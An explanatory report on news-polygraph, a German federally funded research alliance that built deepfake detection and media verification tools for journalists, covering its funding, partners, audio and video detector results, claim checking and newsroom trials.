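# news-polygraph: a German federally funded alliance for deepfake detection and media verification, 2022–2026

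## How the alliance was selected and funded, 2022–2023

news-polygraph was a German research alliance that built software to help journalists check text, audio, images and video for manipulation. Five companies, two public broadcasters and three research institutions formed it, most of them in Berlin. Germany's federal research ministry supported the work through RUBIN ("Regionale unternehmerische Bündnisse für Innovation", or regional entrepreneurial alliances for innovation), a programme that aims to make regional economies more competitive. The main phase ran from 1 May 2023 to 30 April 2026. The formal project title also uses the name MOVERA, short for "Multimodal Orchestration for Media-Content Verification". "Multimodal" means that the software handles several kinds of media together.

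### Deepfakes and verification

A deepfake is audio, image or video that AI has generated or altered so that it passes as real. Voice conversion changes a recording of one person to sound like another. Voice cloning speaks any text in a voice copied from a sample, and some systems need only a few seconds of audio. Image and video generators can produce a whole scene or change part of an existing one. *news-polygraph*, the project page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists all of these techniques among the alliance's targets, along with text written by language models such as ChatGPT. A detector may look for traces of editing in a genuine recording or try to recognise fully synthetic material.

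Verification involves more than spotting deepfakes. It means checking whether a piece of media is authentic, where it comes from and whether it shows what is claimed. A genuine photograph of a flood can mislead readers if someone publishes it with the wrong town and year, and no deepfake detector would flag it. A journalist verifying a post picks out the statements that matter and can be checked, compares them with known facts, traces the post to its source, judges how far to trust that source and examines the attached files. She may also have to work out where a picture was taken.

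The time available for checking material varies a good deal. A daily news desk has to decide quickly, while investigative reporters may face terabytes of material that also needs special protection, according to *news-polygraph* by DW Innovation, the development unit of Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle. The alliance planned a trial for each situation, with fast checking at the regional broadcaster rbb and in-depth checking at Deutsche Welle.

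DFKI said the problem was that manipulated media were increasing in both number and quality, so fact-checkers could identify fakes only with great effort. In a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, only 2 percent of internet users said they had never come across fake news, compared with 21 percent in 2023. These figures reflect what people believe they have seen, not the number of fakes in circulation.

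The alliance proposed a single platform with separate tools for each medium, which journalists could use without being AI specialists. When the AI models were not good enough, the platform would pass a small task, such as identifying the place shown in a photograph, to paid helpers outside the newsroom. DFKI distinguished "naïve", trained and expert helpers. DW Innovation, itself a partner in the project, called this combination of journalist, AI and outside expert unique at the time.

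### What RUBIN pays for

RUBIN belongs to "Innovation & Strukturwandel" (innovation and structural change), a family of programmes for structurally weak regions that began in August 2017, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Fördermaßnahme WIR!* (2025), a study of another programme in the family. The family is open to any topic. The research ministry's *Die Bündnisse* describes RUBIN's task as improving strategic cooperation among companies, and between companies and universities or research institutes. The alliances should develop innovations with a high potential for practical use. RUBIN was not a programme against disinformation, so applicants proposing deepfake detection had to justify it as regional business development.

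Hochschule Mainz's *Fördermöglichkeiten für Unternehmen* (2019), a presentation from the time of the first funding round, gives the size of a RUBIN alliance as 7 to 15 partners. The ministry had small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind, according to Universität Göttingen's conference report, *Innovationstagung Bericht*. News-polygraph fitted this description, with ten partners, five of them companies.

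The Bundesforschungsministerium's *Die RUBIN-Experten* lists the nine members of the panel that judged the first round. Only one came from a university. The others worked for companies, investment firms, or the national associations of savings banks and chambers of commerce.

Companies that receive German research grants normally pay part of their own costs. *Projektskizze*, an application form for another federal programme, for electronics research, gives the usual rates as up to 50 percent of costs for companies, with a bonus for smaller ones; up to 100 percent for the non-commercial work of research institutes; and 100 percent plus a 20 percent flat rate for universities. RUBIN's rates may have differed, but a similar split would explain much about the sums below.

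There is little evidence on whether the RUBIN programme works. *Wirkt RUBIN?* (Müller, Knetsch and Bratzke, 2026) assessed it using monitoring data, surveys and grantees' own estimates of what would have happened without the money. Most grantees reached their planned outputs and reported progress in research, cooperation and visibility. The study found no strengthening of transversal competences, meaning skills that carry over from one field to another. Grantees have an obvious reason to say that their alliances would have done worse without RUBIN, and the study cannot show that they would have, because it had no control group or long-term data.

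### From 53 drafts to 15 alliances

news-polygraph applied in RUBIN's second round. Alliances from all over Germany submitted 53 drafts in February 2022, and at the end of September the ministry announced that it had chosen 15 of them, or 28 percent. Brain City Berlin's *news-polygraph*, an article from the city's campaign for its research institutions, reports that each winner could receive up to 12 million euros over a three-year implementation phase. Work was to begin in spring 2023, and the ten partners held their kick-off meeting in Berlin that May.

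In the first round, the ministry had selected alliances for a concept phase before any implementation. It is less clear whether news-polygraph also received money for such a phase. Brain City Berlin mentions no such funding, but it describes the research partners as already developing the platform in 2022 and the grant as paying for "further development". Some work therefore clearly came before May 2023.

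News-polygraph probably had no separately funded concept phase. The best evidence is a list of federally funded projects on disinformation from the previous five years, which the government gave parliament in October 2025 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Desinformation*, 2025). The list would cover a concept grant from 2022, but its only entry for news-polygraph has a start date of 1 May 2023. The government could still have left out a small preparatory grant.

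### The ten partners

The five companies worked in different fields. Crowdee runs a crowdsourcing service, so it was the natural source of the outside helpers. Ubermetrics monitors media coverage for corporate clients. neurocat tests AI systems for quality and robustness, and transfermedia provides services to media producers. delphai used AI to turn websites, news and financial statements into structured data about companies.

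Deutsche Welle and rbb (Rundfunk Berlin-Brandenburg) were the practice partners. They tested the tools in everyday journalism, and Deutsche Welle also coordinated the list of user needs and experimented with deepfakes. The research partners were DFKI, the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin) and the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology (Fraunhofer IDMT) in Thuringia. DFKI's work included detecting fake audio and video. TU Berlin's XplaiNLP group, led by Vera Schmitt, took on text analysis in a sub-project (one partner's separately funded share of the work) named TextBase.

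DFKI states that the three academic partners led all the AI development and scientific research. This is slightly at odds with the programme's focus on business-led alliances. Companies made up half of the members, but publicly funded institutes were to develop the core technology, and much would depend on whether a company could later turn it into a product.

XplaiNLP's later page, *news-polygraph*, lists nine partners where other accounts list ten, because it omits TU Berlin, the group's own university. The lower count does not indicate that a partner left.

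The only real change in the alliance's membership came from the sale of delphai. On 22 February 2024, Intapp, an American maker of software for law, consulting and investment firms, announced an agreement to buy the company (Intapp, 2024). The government's list of October 2025 names Intapp Germany GmbH in delphai's place, so the alliance still had ten members. Intapp said it would build delphai's AI into its own products and put the Berlin team at the centre of its data strategy, so the jobs may well have stayed in Berlin. But the sale raises a question about the regional aim, because control of one of the five regional companies moved to California less than a year into the grant.

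### The money

Published funding totals for the alliance differ. *BMBF Project*, a page about TU Berlin's part in the alliance, gives a "total funding volume" of 12,775,884 euros, which is more than the RUBIN maximum. The government's list puts federal funding at 9.701 million euros, well below that maximum.

| Item | Amount in euros | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| RUBIN maximum per alliance | 12,000,000 | Brain City Berlin |
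| Total volume of news-polygraph | 12,775,884 | *BMBF Project* |
| Federal funding for news-polygraph | 9,701,000 (rounded) | Deutscher Bundestag |
| Gap between the two totals | about 3,075,000 | subtraction |
| TU Berlin (TextBase) | 1,492,547 | *BMBF Project* |
| The other nine partners together | about 8,208,000 | federal funding minus TU Berlin's grant |

The most likely explanation is that the higher figure is the cost of the whole project, including the partners' own contributions. The gap of 3.07 million euros is a plausible size for those contributions. If the five companies covered half of their own costs and nobody else contributed, their combined budgets would be about 6.15 million euros, a little under half of the project's cost. If small firms received a higher funding rate, the budgets would have to be larger. This calculation doesn't confirm the explanation, since neither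 source explains the difference and the award could also have changed between the two statements.

TU Berlin's grant is 11.7 percent of the higher total and 15.4 percent of the federal money. Neither source lists the individual grants to the other nine partners, so these figures do not show how much went to the companies, which RUBIN exists to support, and how much to DFKI, Fraunhofer IDMT and the broadcasters.

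In February 2022, the month the RUBIN drafts came in, the minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, presented the ministry's dedicated funding priority on digital disinformation campaigns. She called targeted disinformation a growing threat to democracy. L3S's *FakeNarratives* (2022), an announcement by a participating research centre, reports that ten projects would share 15 million euros over three years. news-polygraph alone received nearly two thirds as much.

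The government's later list also has ten projects under this heading, with grants totalling 16.84 million euros. Without a study of communication strategies against disinformation campaigns, which did not start until September 2023, the total is almost exactly 15 million. The smallest grant, 0.91 million, funded a comparison of narratives in public-service and alternative news videos. The largest, 3.2 million, was less than a third of news-polygraph's grant and went to VERITAS, a project to detect false health information with AI.

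Some of the alliance's members also received money from these neighbouring projects. Ubermetrics was a partner in VERITAS, and TU Berlin took part in noFake, which built an assistant for crowdworkers who look for disinformation. Fraunhofer IDMT had a separate grant of 1.1 million euros from the ministry's civil security research programme to help investigators detect synthetic and disguised voices. All three projects ran until late 2024, well after news-polygraph had started, so it is harder to credit any one result to the RUBIN grant alone.

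XplaiNLP describes news-polygraph as the biggest research project in RUBIN. Confirming this would require comparing its grant with those of the other alliances, but it is the largest entry in the government's disinformation list. Excluding the Foreign Office, federal spending on disinformation rose from 4.9 million euros in 2020 to 12.7 million in 2022 and 27.2 million in 2024. Spread evenly over three years, the news-polygraph grant would make up about 12 percent of the 2024 figure.

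### The objection in parliament

The list exists because the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), the largest opposition party, submitted written questions to the government in 2025. The AfD accepted that disinformation exists, but objected that officials can rarely establish whether a person spread a falsehood knowingly and with what intention, especially in a political dispute. It argued that any such judgement would need a state standard of truth. The party suspected that the topic was a pretext for discrediting inconvenient opinions, and that talk of foreign influence opened the way to monitoring speech at home. It therefore wanted a closer look at the research grants, but its questions did not single out news-polygraph.

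The government rejected the suspicion in its answer of 2 October 2025. It said it deals only with manipulation by foreign states and those acting for them, and that it looks at deceptive tactics and concealed authorship. It also pointed to the Federal Constitutional Court, which has consistently held that freedom of opinion does not protect factual claims that are knowingly or demonstrably untrue.

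The AfD's objection has little force against news-polygraph's tests for synthetic voices, which require no view on the speaker's politics or motives. It has more force against software that rates the claims in a text, because somebody has to choose the facts to compare them with. The government's reply does not quite settle that point. A platform that examines any file a journalist uploads will handle domestic material as readily as foreign material, and the Deutscher Bundestag paper names investigating authorities among the possible later users. However, journalists were to be the first users, and the government knew of no state application that had come out of any of the projects.

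The AfD also asked whether anyone had evaluated the funded work. The government replied that whole programmes are regularly evaluated, that it keeps no central record of evaluations of individual projects, and that the projects publish no annual reports.

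## Detecting fake audio and video, 2023–2026

DFKI's part of news-polygraph was TrustBase, a sub-project that ran for the full three years of the grant. Its researchers built detectors for synthetic speech, recordings with only a few words replaced, and manipulated video. The fullest account is their final report to the ministry, *Abschlussbericht Teil II* by Das, El Kheir and Polzehl (2026). The German reads like a machine translation. For example, one table gives the training objective as "V. Chr.", German for "BC", presumably a mistranslation of BCE (binary cross-entropy). Some of the figures also differ from those in the underlying research papers, so the papers are the better source.

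### From a recording to a score

*Generalizable Audio Spoofing Detection using Non-Semantic Representations* (Das, El Kheir and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical detector. The program cuts or pads the recording to six seconds and divides it into windows of 200 milliseconds. An existing speech model turns each window into a list of 1,024 numbers that describe the sound. Side by side, these lists form a grid with time along one axis. A smaller neural network detects local patterns in the grid, tracks them over time and gives the most informative windows more weight. It outputs one number for "real" and one for "fake", which together yield a score.

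The network learns from labelled examples. DFKI trained most of its speech detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of English read speech and fakes made from it. A detector that has picked up peculiarities of its training data can do very well on similar recordings and still fail on others, so the researchers also tested on harder datasets. Two sets from 2021 contain telephone-quality speech and compressed audio. In-the-Wild has 31,779 clips of English-speaking celebrities and politicians from public sources, and its documentation does not identify the software used to make the fakes. ASVspoof 5 has 138,688 real and 542,086 fake utterances, covering 32 kinds of attack. According to *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026), some of these attacks alter speech that is already fake to fool a detector.

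### What an error rate means for a newsroom

Turning a detector's score into a verdict of real or fake requires a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings flagged. A perfect detector has an EER of 0 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent.

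DFKI's best result on In-the-Wild was an equal error rate (EER) of 6.03 percent, the point at which a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real clips. If a newsroom ran 10,000 clips through such a detector and 100 were fake, the detector would catch about 94 fakes and wrongly flag about 597 real clips. Only about one alert in seven would be correct. Of the 9,309 clips without an alert, only about 6 would be fake.

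These proportions depend on how common fakes are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 clips were fake, about four in five alerts would be correct, and the share of fakes may be closer to that for a journalist who checks only suspicious clips. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), a paper on voice-based identity checks, points out that the EER doesn't reflect how common fakes are or how serious each kind of mistake is. Researchers also find the equal-error threshold afterwards, using the correct answers, while a newsroom has to choose a threshold in advance.

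Vera Schmitt said in DFKI's *Targeting deepfakes* that "there will never be an AI that can recognise everything." The article argues that people must check the AI's assessments and supply the context, partly because models are poor at recognising an intention to deceive.

### A small detector that works on raw sound

Speech synthesis often leaves traces in a narrow band of frequencies or a short stretch of time. *BiCrossMamba-ST* (El Kheir, Polzehl and Möller, 2025) presents a detector that examines both frequency and time and needs no existing speech model. Seventy adjustable filters split the waveform into frequency bands, and further layers turn the result into a map of frequency against time. The network gives more weight to the regions of the map most useful for telling real speech from fake. One branch then processes the map by frequency and another by time. The branches exchange information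 before the network combines their outputs into a score.

Both branches use Mamba, a type of neural network for long sequences. Mamba keeps a running summary *h* of the earlier input and updates it with the new input *x* using *h′ = Ah + Bx*. It calculates *B* from the input, so it can add informative sounds to the summary and largely leave out irrelevant ones. DFKI ran Mamba forwards and backwards through each sequence.

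BiCrossMamba-ST has 516,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. On telephone-quality speech its EER was 3.39 percent, against 10.51 percent for AASIST, an older detector commonly used for comparison. RawBMamba, an earlier Mamba-based detector from another group, was slightly better at 3.28 percent. On compressed audio BiCrossMamba-ST had the lowest EER at 14.77 percent, compared with 15.85 percent for RawBMamba. DFKI's figures are the best of three training runs, and the averages were 3.99 percent for telephone speech and 16.20 percent for compressed audio.

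Removing the network's frequency branch raised the EER on compressed audio to 20.59 percent, compared with 18.03 percent when the time branch was removed, so the frequency patterns seem to matter more.

ASVspoof 5 was much harder. BiCrossMamba-ST had an EER of 29.53 percent, even after training on that collection's own data, and AASIST had 29.12 percent. A tool that gets nearly three in ten recordings wrong is of little use for checking news. BiCrossMamba-ST led on a second measure, which weights the two kinds of error by how serious they are.

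### Reusing large speech models

DFKI got lower error rates by starting from self-supervised speech models. These learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. The common ones have 12 or 24 main layers, each of which processes the previous layer's output.

El Kheir, Samih and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, investigated which layers of SSL models a detector needs. They left six such models unchanged and trained a classifier on a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, *h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …*, with weights that add up to one. The classifier learned the weights during training, so a high weight marks a layer it relied on. The lower layers generally received the highest weights for speech, song and background sound.

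The researchers then discarded the upper layers. On average across the test sets, the small models had an EER of 20.98 percent with six layers and 21.74 percent with all twelve. The large models had 17.78 percent with twelve layers and 17.97 percent with all 24. Half of the layers were therefore enough, and a detector with fewer layers needs less computation and runs faster. On partly faked speech, however, the full models usually did a little better.

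This is probably because lower layers preserve details of the sound, while upper layers represent more of the words and meaning. *Spooftral* (2026) supports this explanation with a different kind of model, a language model called Voxtral that accepts audio. Features taken before Voxtral's language layers separated real from fake speech better than features taken after them.

Das and colleagues went further and used features that leave out most of the meaning of what is said. They started from TRILL, a speech model from 2020, and its successors, TRILLsson. TRILL is based on the idea, set out in *Towards Learning a Universal Non-Semantic Representation of Speech* (2020), that a speaker's identity, language and emotional state change more slowly than the sounds and words. Its training therefore favours features that stay stable over time.

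With these non-semantic features, DFKI reached an EER of 20.08 percent on In-the-Wild, against 43.01 percent for AASIST. The improvement is large, but AASIST's result was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The version that did best on compressed audio, with an EER of 13.27 percent, was not the best on In-the-Wild, where its EER was 27.52 percent.

The researchers attribute the gain to the absence of semantic information in the TRILLsson features. As evidence, they report that the EER on telephone speech rose from 6.36 to 28.78 percent when they replaced these features with those of XLS-R, a self-supervised model. Yet in the study of layers, a closely related model reached 4.63 percent on the same test when the classifier could use all 24 layers. How a detector uses a speech model may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

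### Combining two descriptions of the sound

*Two Views, One Truth* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2025) combines a self-supervised speech model with spectral features, which use fixed formulas to describe how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. In the best version, the speech model's output for each moment serves as a query that selects the relevant spectral features. AASIST, used here only as the final classifier, then produces the score.

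The fusion reduced the EER on In-the-Wild from 14.03 percent with the speech model alone to 6.03 percent. The best result with spectral features alone was 33.68 percent. When the network set the weight of each source itself, it gave the spectral features 15 to 22 percent. *HoliAntiSpoof* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an audio language model, which detected fakes better on most datasets when it also received low-level acoustic features.

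In the paper's comparison from July 2025, the next-best detector on In-the-Wild was Nes2Net-X with 6.60 percent. It did better than DFKI's detector on compressed audio, with 1.91 percent against 2.71 percent. DFKI tried twelve combinations and chose the best by its results on the test sets themselves, so 6.03 percent is probably a little optimistic. The weakest of the twelve still reached 9.35 percent, well below the figure for the speech model alone.

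In *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Scale Convolutional Adapter for Synthetic Speech Detection*, El Kheir, Ritter-Guttierez and colleagues (2025) train a small add-on of 3.17 million parameters instead of all 317 million in the speech model. This lowered the average equal error rate (EER) over five test sets from 7.07 to 5.91 percent.

| Detector | Telephone speech | Compressed audio | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
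|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (older detector) | 10.51 | 20.04 | 43.01 | 29.12* |
| BiCrossMamba-ST | 3.39 | 14.77 | – | 29.53* |
| Non-semantic features, best on In-the-Wild | 6.36 | 17.17 | 20.08 | – |
| Speech model alone | – | 5.29 | 14.03 | 23.88 |
| Speech model with spectral features | – | 2.71 | 6.03 | 18.08 |
| Speech model with adapter | – | 1.89 | 7.92 | 5.97* |

*EER in percent; lower is better. An asterisk marks training on ASVspoof 5's own data. The other results come from training on ASVspoof 2019.*

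The adapter's low EER on ASVspoof 5 is largely due to the training data. In the same paper, a fully retrained speech model with the AASIST classifier had an EER of 7.12 percent after training on ASVspoof 5, compared with 23.88 percent in the fusion paper, where it was trained on the 2019 collection. A newsroom would therefore need to update its detector regularly with fakes from new speech generators, because even a good design loses much of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

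### Altered fragments, other languages and poor recordings

A forger may replace just one phrase in a genuine interview. DFKI trained a detector to examine short, overlapping windows for the points where real speech changes to fake speech and back. Its EERs on two unfamiliar test sets were 23.83 and 22.63 percent, after the researchers had adjusted the training data to resemble those sets more closely. In the study of layers, the full speech models had EERs of 1.9 to 3.5 percent on the first of these sets, but they had been trained on examples from the same collection. Detectors can therefore find partly altered speech, but they make many more errors when the alterations come from an unfamiliar source.

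In that study, EERs were mostly below 1 percent on the English ASVspoof 2019 collection, about 10 percent on a Spanish collection and between 45 and 74 percent on two Chinese test sets. The highest values are worse than guessing, although the researchers had trained those detectors on Chinese data. The collections differ in their recordings and types of fake as well as in language. None of the papers gives a separate result for German, the main language of rbb's journalists.

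DFKI examined such gaps more directly in a fairness study of over 20 languages. According to the final report, EERs for European languages were 5 to 10 percent lower than for African and Asian ones, mainly because of unbalanced training data. It is unclear whether this means percentage points. Each one-point drop in recording quality on the PESQ scale, which runs from 1.0 to 4.5 in this study, raised the EER by about 3 to 5 percent. Differences between male and female voices were larger for speech generated from text than for converted voices.

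The final report describes the study as the most comprehensive published analysis of its kind, but it is not among the project's seven listed publications. Its results appear only in a short table without error rates for individual languages. Outsiders can't yet check the finding or work out how far a journalist should discount a score for a language such as Hausa or Hindi.

### Sound and picture together

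For video, DFKI used AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of about a million clips with part of the sound, the picture or both altered, and compared two ways of combining the evidence. Early fusion joins the audio and video features first and trains one network on them. Late fusion starts with two already trained detectors, one for audio and one for video, and trains only a connecting layer and the final classifier.

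| Method | EER for audio | EER for video |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 2.14 | 5.12 |
| Early fusion | 38.24 | 50.47 |
| Late fusion | 2.11 | 4.95 |

Early fusion failed because the training did not converge. DFKI attributes this to the network having to learn the relation between sound and picture from scratch, with too little data. Late fusion worked, but it improved on the separate detectors by only 0.03 percentage points for audio and 0.17 for video. These results come from the collection on which DFKI trained the models, and no listed paper reports how the video detector performs on material from the internet.

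### The contests of 2026

DFKI entered two international contests near the end of the grant. The first, ESDD 2026, covered fake environmental sound rather than speech. DFKI combined models trained on general audio with the BiCrossMamba-ST network, added outside recordings to the training data, and pooled the scores of several detectors. It won one track with an EER of 0.25 percent and came second in the other with 0.80 percent.

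The WildSpoof challenge tested whether a system can confirm a speaker's identity and reject fake voices at the same time. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) states the goal of moving the field beyond clean, controlled recordings. DFKI's system first runs a deepfake detector. If the detector flags the recording as fake, the system gives it a fixed score of −5. Otherwise, a second network compares the voice with that of the claimed speaker.

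The contest scored systems by a-DCF, an error measure for which lower is better. According to *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), a wrong acceptance counts ten times as much as a wrong rejection, and the share of fakes is set at 5 percent of attempts. DFKI scored 0.2022 on the final test. A University of Zurich team did marginally better with 0.2017 (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, 2026), and a Turkish and Finnish team scored 0.2163 (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks*, 2026). DFKI thus scored about as well as other serious entrants, but the final report gives no ranking for this contest.

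All three teams did much better on familiar material. DFKI's cost was only 0.0318 on SpoofCeleb, which it had trained on. The Turkish and Finnish team's cost rose from 0.0515 on the preliminary test to more than four times that on the final one. The Zurich detector had an EER of 0.16 percent for fakes on familiar data, but Farhadipour and colleagues report that unseen collections such as ASVspoof 5 remained a critical challenge.

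### Discrepancies in the final report

Several comparisons in the final report rest on figures that differ from those in the papers.

| Result (EER in percent) | Final report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST on telephone speech | 14.12 | 10.51 |
| RawBMamba on telephone speech | 3.81 | 3.28 |
| Speech model without fusion, average | 7.94 | 10.87 |
| Large speech model with AASIST on Chinese speech | 11.27 | 49.69 and 61.31 (two test sets) |

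According to the final report, BiCrossMamba-ST improved on AASIST by 67.74 percent on telephone speech. That percentage follows from the paper's figure, but the table in the final report implies 76 percent. The table also ranks DFKI ahead of RawBMamba, which was slightly better. The 38 percent reduction claimed for the fusion method roughly matches the paper, where the average EER fell from 10.87 to 6.80 percent, but the reduction would be only 14 percent from the baseline in the final report. Some of the errors make DFKI's results look better and others make them look worse, so carelessness is a more likely cause than exaggeration. The error for Chinese speech is still serious, because it makes a detector that was no better than guessing look fairly good.

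The final report also describes all seven publications as peer-reviewed, but its list names a venue for only two. It places the study of layers in the Findings of NAACL 2025 and the environmental-sound paper at a workshop. The other five, including those on BiCrossMamba-ST and the fusion method, are listed only as preprints. One of these, the paper on non-semantic features by Das and colleagues, is listed as a 2024 preprint but appeared at Interspeech 2025, a major speech conference. The summary mentions ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference, but does not identify which paper went there.

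## Text checking, the shared platform and the newsroom trials, 2023–2026

TU Berlin's sub-project, TextBase, dealt with written material. *BMBF Project* gives its full title as "Textbasierte Analyseverfahren für Multi-Modale Fake-News Identifizierung", or text-based methods for identifying multimodal fake news. TU Berlin and DFKI developed labels for checkable claims and for the way a text frames a political issue. They also evaluated software that recognises names, splits a text into sections and works out what each pronoun refers to, which is necessary for checking a claim such as "she halved the budget".

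### From AI-written text to single claims

news-polygraph had set out to detect text written by language models, but it dropped the idea of a stand-alone detector. In DFKI's final report, Das and colleagues explain that detection based on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two older language models, was too imprecise for journalists. Human and AI writing overlap too much at the level of whole documents. A language model learns to produce the words a person would probably write, so a great many passages could come from either. Any threshold that catches most of the AI text will also flag a lot of human authors. The final report gives no error rates for the abandoned method, and newer models, which write more fluently, are unlikely to have made the task easier.

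The final version checks whether individual claims are verifiable and whether the sources cited in a text are consistent with it. For example, if a post states that a study found a vaccine doubled the risk of stroke, the software can compare the post with the study, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the post. This is closer to what a journalist needs to know than whether a chatbot was used, since a press office may use one to polish an accurate statement, and people also write false statements unaided.

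Das and colleagues report higher precision from this design, but again give no figures. Checking citations also partly addresses the concern, raised in parliament, that somebody has to choose the facts for comparison, because the author of the text has already chosen the source. The method does not help with claims that cite no source, or with accurate citations of bad sources.

In the text research, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) explores how to set fact-checking tasks for large language models and assess their answers. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) covers checking climate claims against science and sorting them by disinformation narrative. Four people extended the data for checking the claims, and four others labelled the data for sorting them. The news-polygraph grant partly funded both papers. Japanese research funds also supported the fact-checking paper,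 and a German research-data consortium also supported *ClimateCheck 2026*.

### An experiment with explanations

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell when to believe an AI rating. They recruited 600 people and excluded 167 who failed the control questions, leaving 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. These participants judged eight news items about the environment, crime and gender, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from an AI.

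The researchers simulated the AI by preparing its ratings and explanations by hand. They deliberately made two of the eight ratings wrong, rating one true item as fake and one fake item as true. Each participant saw one of three versions. The first gave only the rating and basic details about the article. The second added a readability score and highlighted important claims in yellow and emotional language in cyan. The third added a short written explanation.

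| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI alone | – | 75% |
| 406 crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| 27 journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers improved from about 5.8 to 6.6 correct items out of eight. The journalists gained roughly two correct answers out of 216, which was not statistically significant. The journalists were already more accurate than the AI, so a better system might still help them.

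Crowdworkers who saw written explanations came close to the journalists' accuracy. But only ten journalists used that version, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups. The statistics for the three versions compare crowdworkers with journalists, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from the rating itself.

But explanations also increased trust in the AI, and crowdworkers followed its wrong ratings more often than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues found overreliance particularly with the written explanations, which were idealised texts drawn from human fact-checks. A real system's explanations would sometimes contain made-up reasons. In a newsroom, a well-written justification could make a wrong verdict more convincing.

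*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment. The numbers of people recruited and excluded and several test statistics match. BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute, describes the paper as a continuation of the earlier work, and *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* also reports on the same 433 people. These papers therefore describe one experiment. *Beyond Transparency* gives the sample as 406 people including the journalists, which conflicts with the earlier count.

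Its new material comes from open questions. In about 69 percent of answers, participants named the source's reputation and credibility as the main reason to trust an article, and in 16 percent they mentioned checking facts. They wanted a link to the original, the publication date, a second source and a way to report the AI's mistakes. Of those who saw only the rating, 20.3 percent asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 10.0 percent of those shown highlights and 8.3 percent of those shown written explanations.

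### Audio forensics at Fraunhofer IDMT

DFKI's speech detectors mostly sort recordings into real and fake. Fraunhofer IDMT also looks for traces of how someone recorded, encoded and edited a file. The institute's *Media Forensics* compares this to testing a scientific theory and says that whoever supplies a recording should make claims about it that an examiner can try to disprove. Its example is a file supposedly recorded on an iPhone 6 in Amsterdam on 6 December 2022 and never processed afterwards. Signs of a different microphone or of a cut would refute that account. Other techniques work out which of several copies came first, or recognise background sounds that may help identify where a recording was made.

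Projects that predate news-polygraph developed the core methods of this technology, and one of them, DIGGER, adapted the tools for journalists and built them into the verification platform Truly Media. The institute credits news-polygraph with embedding such tools in a larger platform with crowdsourcing and recommendation systems, and with adapting older active authentication prototypes for journalism. In active authentication, a broadcaster signs and marks its own material so that others can later confirm it is authentic. This protects genuine recordings only if their producers take part.

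The Content Verification Toolbox is Fraunhofer IDMT's product for detecting manipulated and synthetic audio. The institute announced that it would show the toolbox at IBC, a broadcasting trade fair in Amsterdam, in September 2026. The institute does not attribute the toolbox to news-polygraph, and many grants have funded its audio research, so the toolbox can't be counted as a result of this project alone.

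### The companies and the crowd

Crowdee did the most visible work among the companies. It designed the platform's workflow with DFKI and repeatedly tested the connected services. Schmitt and colleagues also recruited participants through its crowdsourcing site. transfermedia worked on the shared data model. DFKI's final report covers only its own sub-project and does not describe what delphai, neurocat or Ubermetrics delivered.

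News-polygraph was supposed to stand out by using outside helpers for tasks such as locating a photograph. DW Innovation also planned to explore how these helpers could support investigations. But Das and colleagues describe no task that outside helpers carried out in either trial, and they describe Crowdee's role in terms of software integration.

In the experiment, untrained crowdworkers were much worse than journalists at judging whether a news item was true, which suggests that a newsroom would gain little by asking them for verdicts. They might be more useful for locating photographs, because a journalist can check a suggested street against maps and other pictures. In confidential investigations, however, sending a leaked picture to paid outsiders could expose the source.

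### A video clip on the platform

Suppose a journalist uploads a short video of a politician's speech. The platform immediately returns a request ID, so she can carry on working during the analysis. n8n, a tool that links separate programs into one workflow, passes the clip to four DFKI services in the cloud and later collects their results:

- Speech synthesis detection looks for an artificial voice.
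- Speech manipulation detection looks for altered passages and records when they begin and end.
- Transcription identifies the language and turns the speech into text with time markers.
- Video manipulation detection examines picture and sound. DFKI added this service in the third year.

The services produce different kinds of results, so an adapter converts each one into a shared data model. The model has fields for the detection score, the confidence, the times of suspect passages and details about the file. This lets the platform store and display results from different partners together. The model kept changing, so DFKI had to update its adapters in all three years.

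The time markers link the detectors' results to words in the transcript. If the manipulation service flags the stretch from 12.4 to 13.1 seconds and the transcript has "did not" at that point, the platform can mark those two words. The journalist then knows which part to compare with another recording of the speech. The transcript can also go to the text tools, which is useful when the recording is genuine but the politician's statement is false.

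Finally, a traffic light combines the results into one signal. Das and colleagues do not give the rule for combining them, although the choice makes a big difference. If four independent services each wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine clips, and any single alert turned the light red, about 19 percent of genuine clips would get a red light (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185). A rule that required several alerts would miss more fakes, especially those with only one altered element. A green light also does not mean that the video shows what its caption claims.

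### Legal requirements

In the second year, the partners, including DFKI, finished a review of the EU's data protection law, its AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. They built in transparency, documentation and human control. Journalists asked for limits on storing and processing audio.

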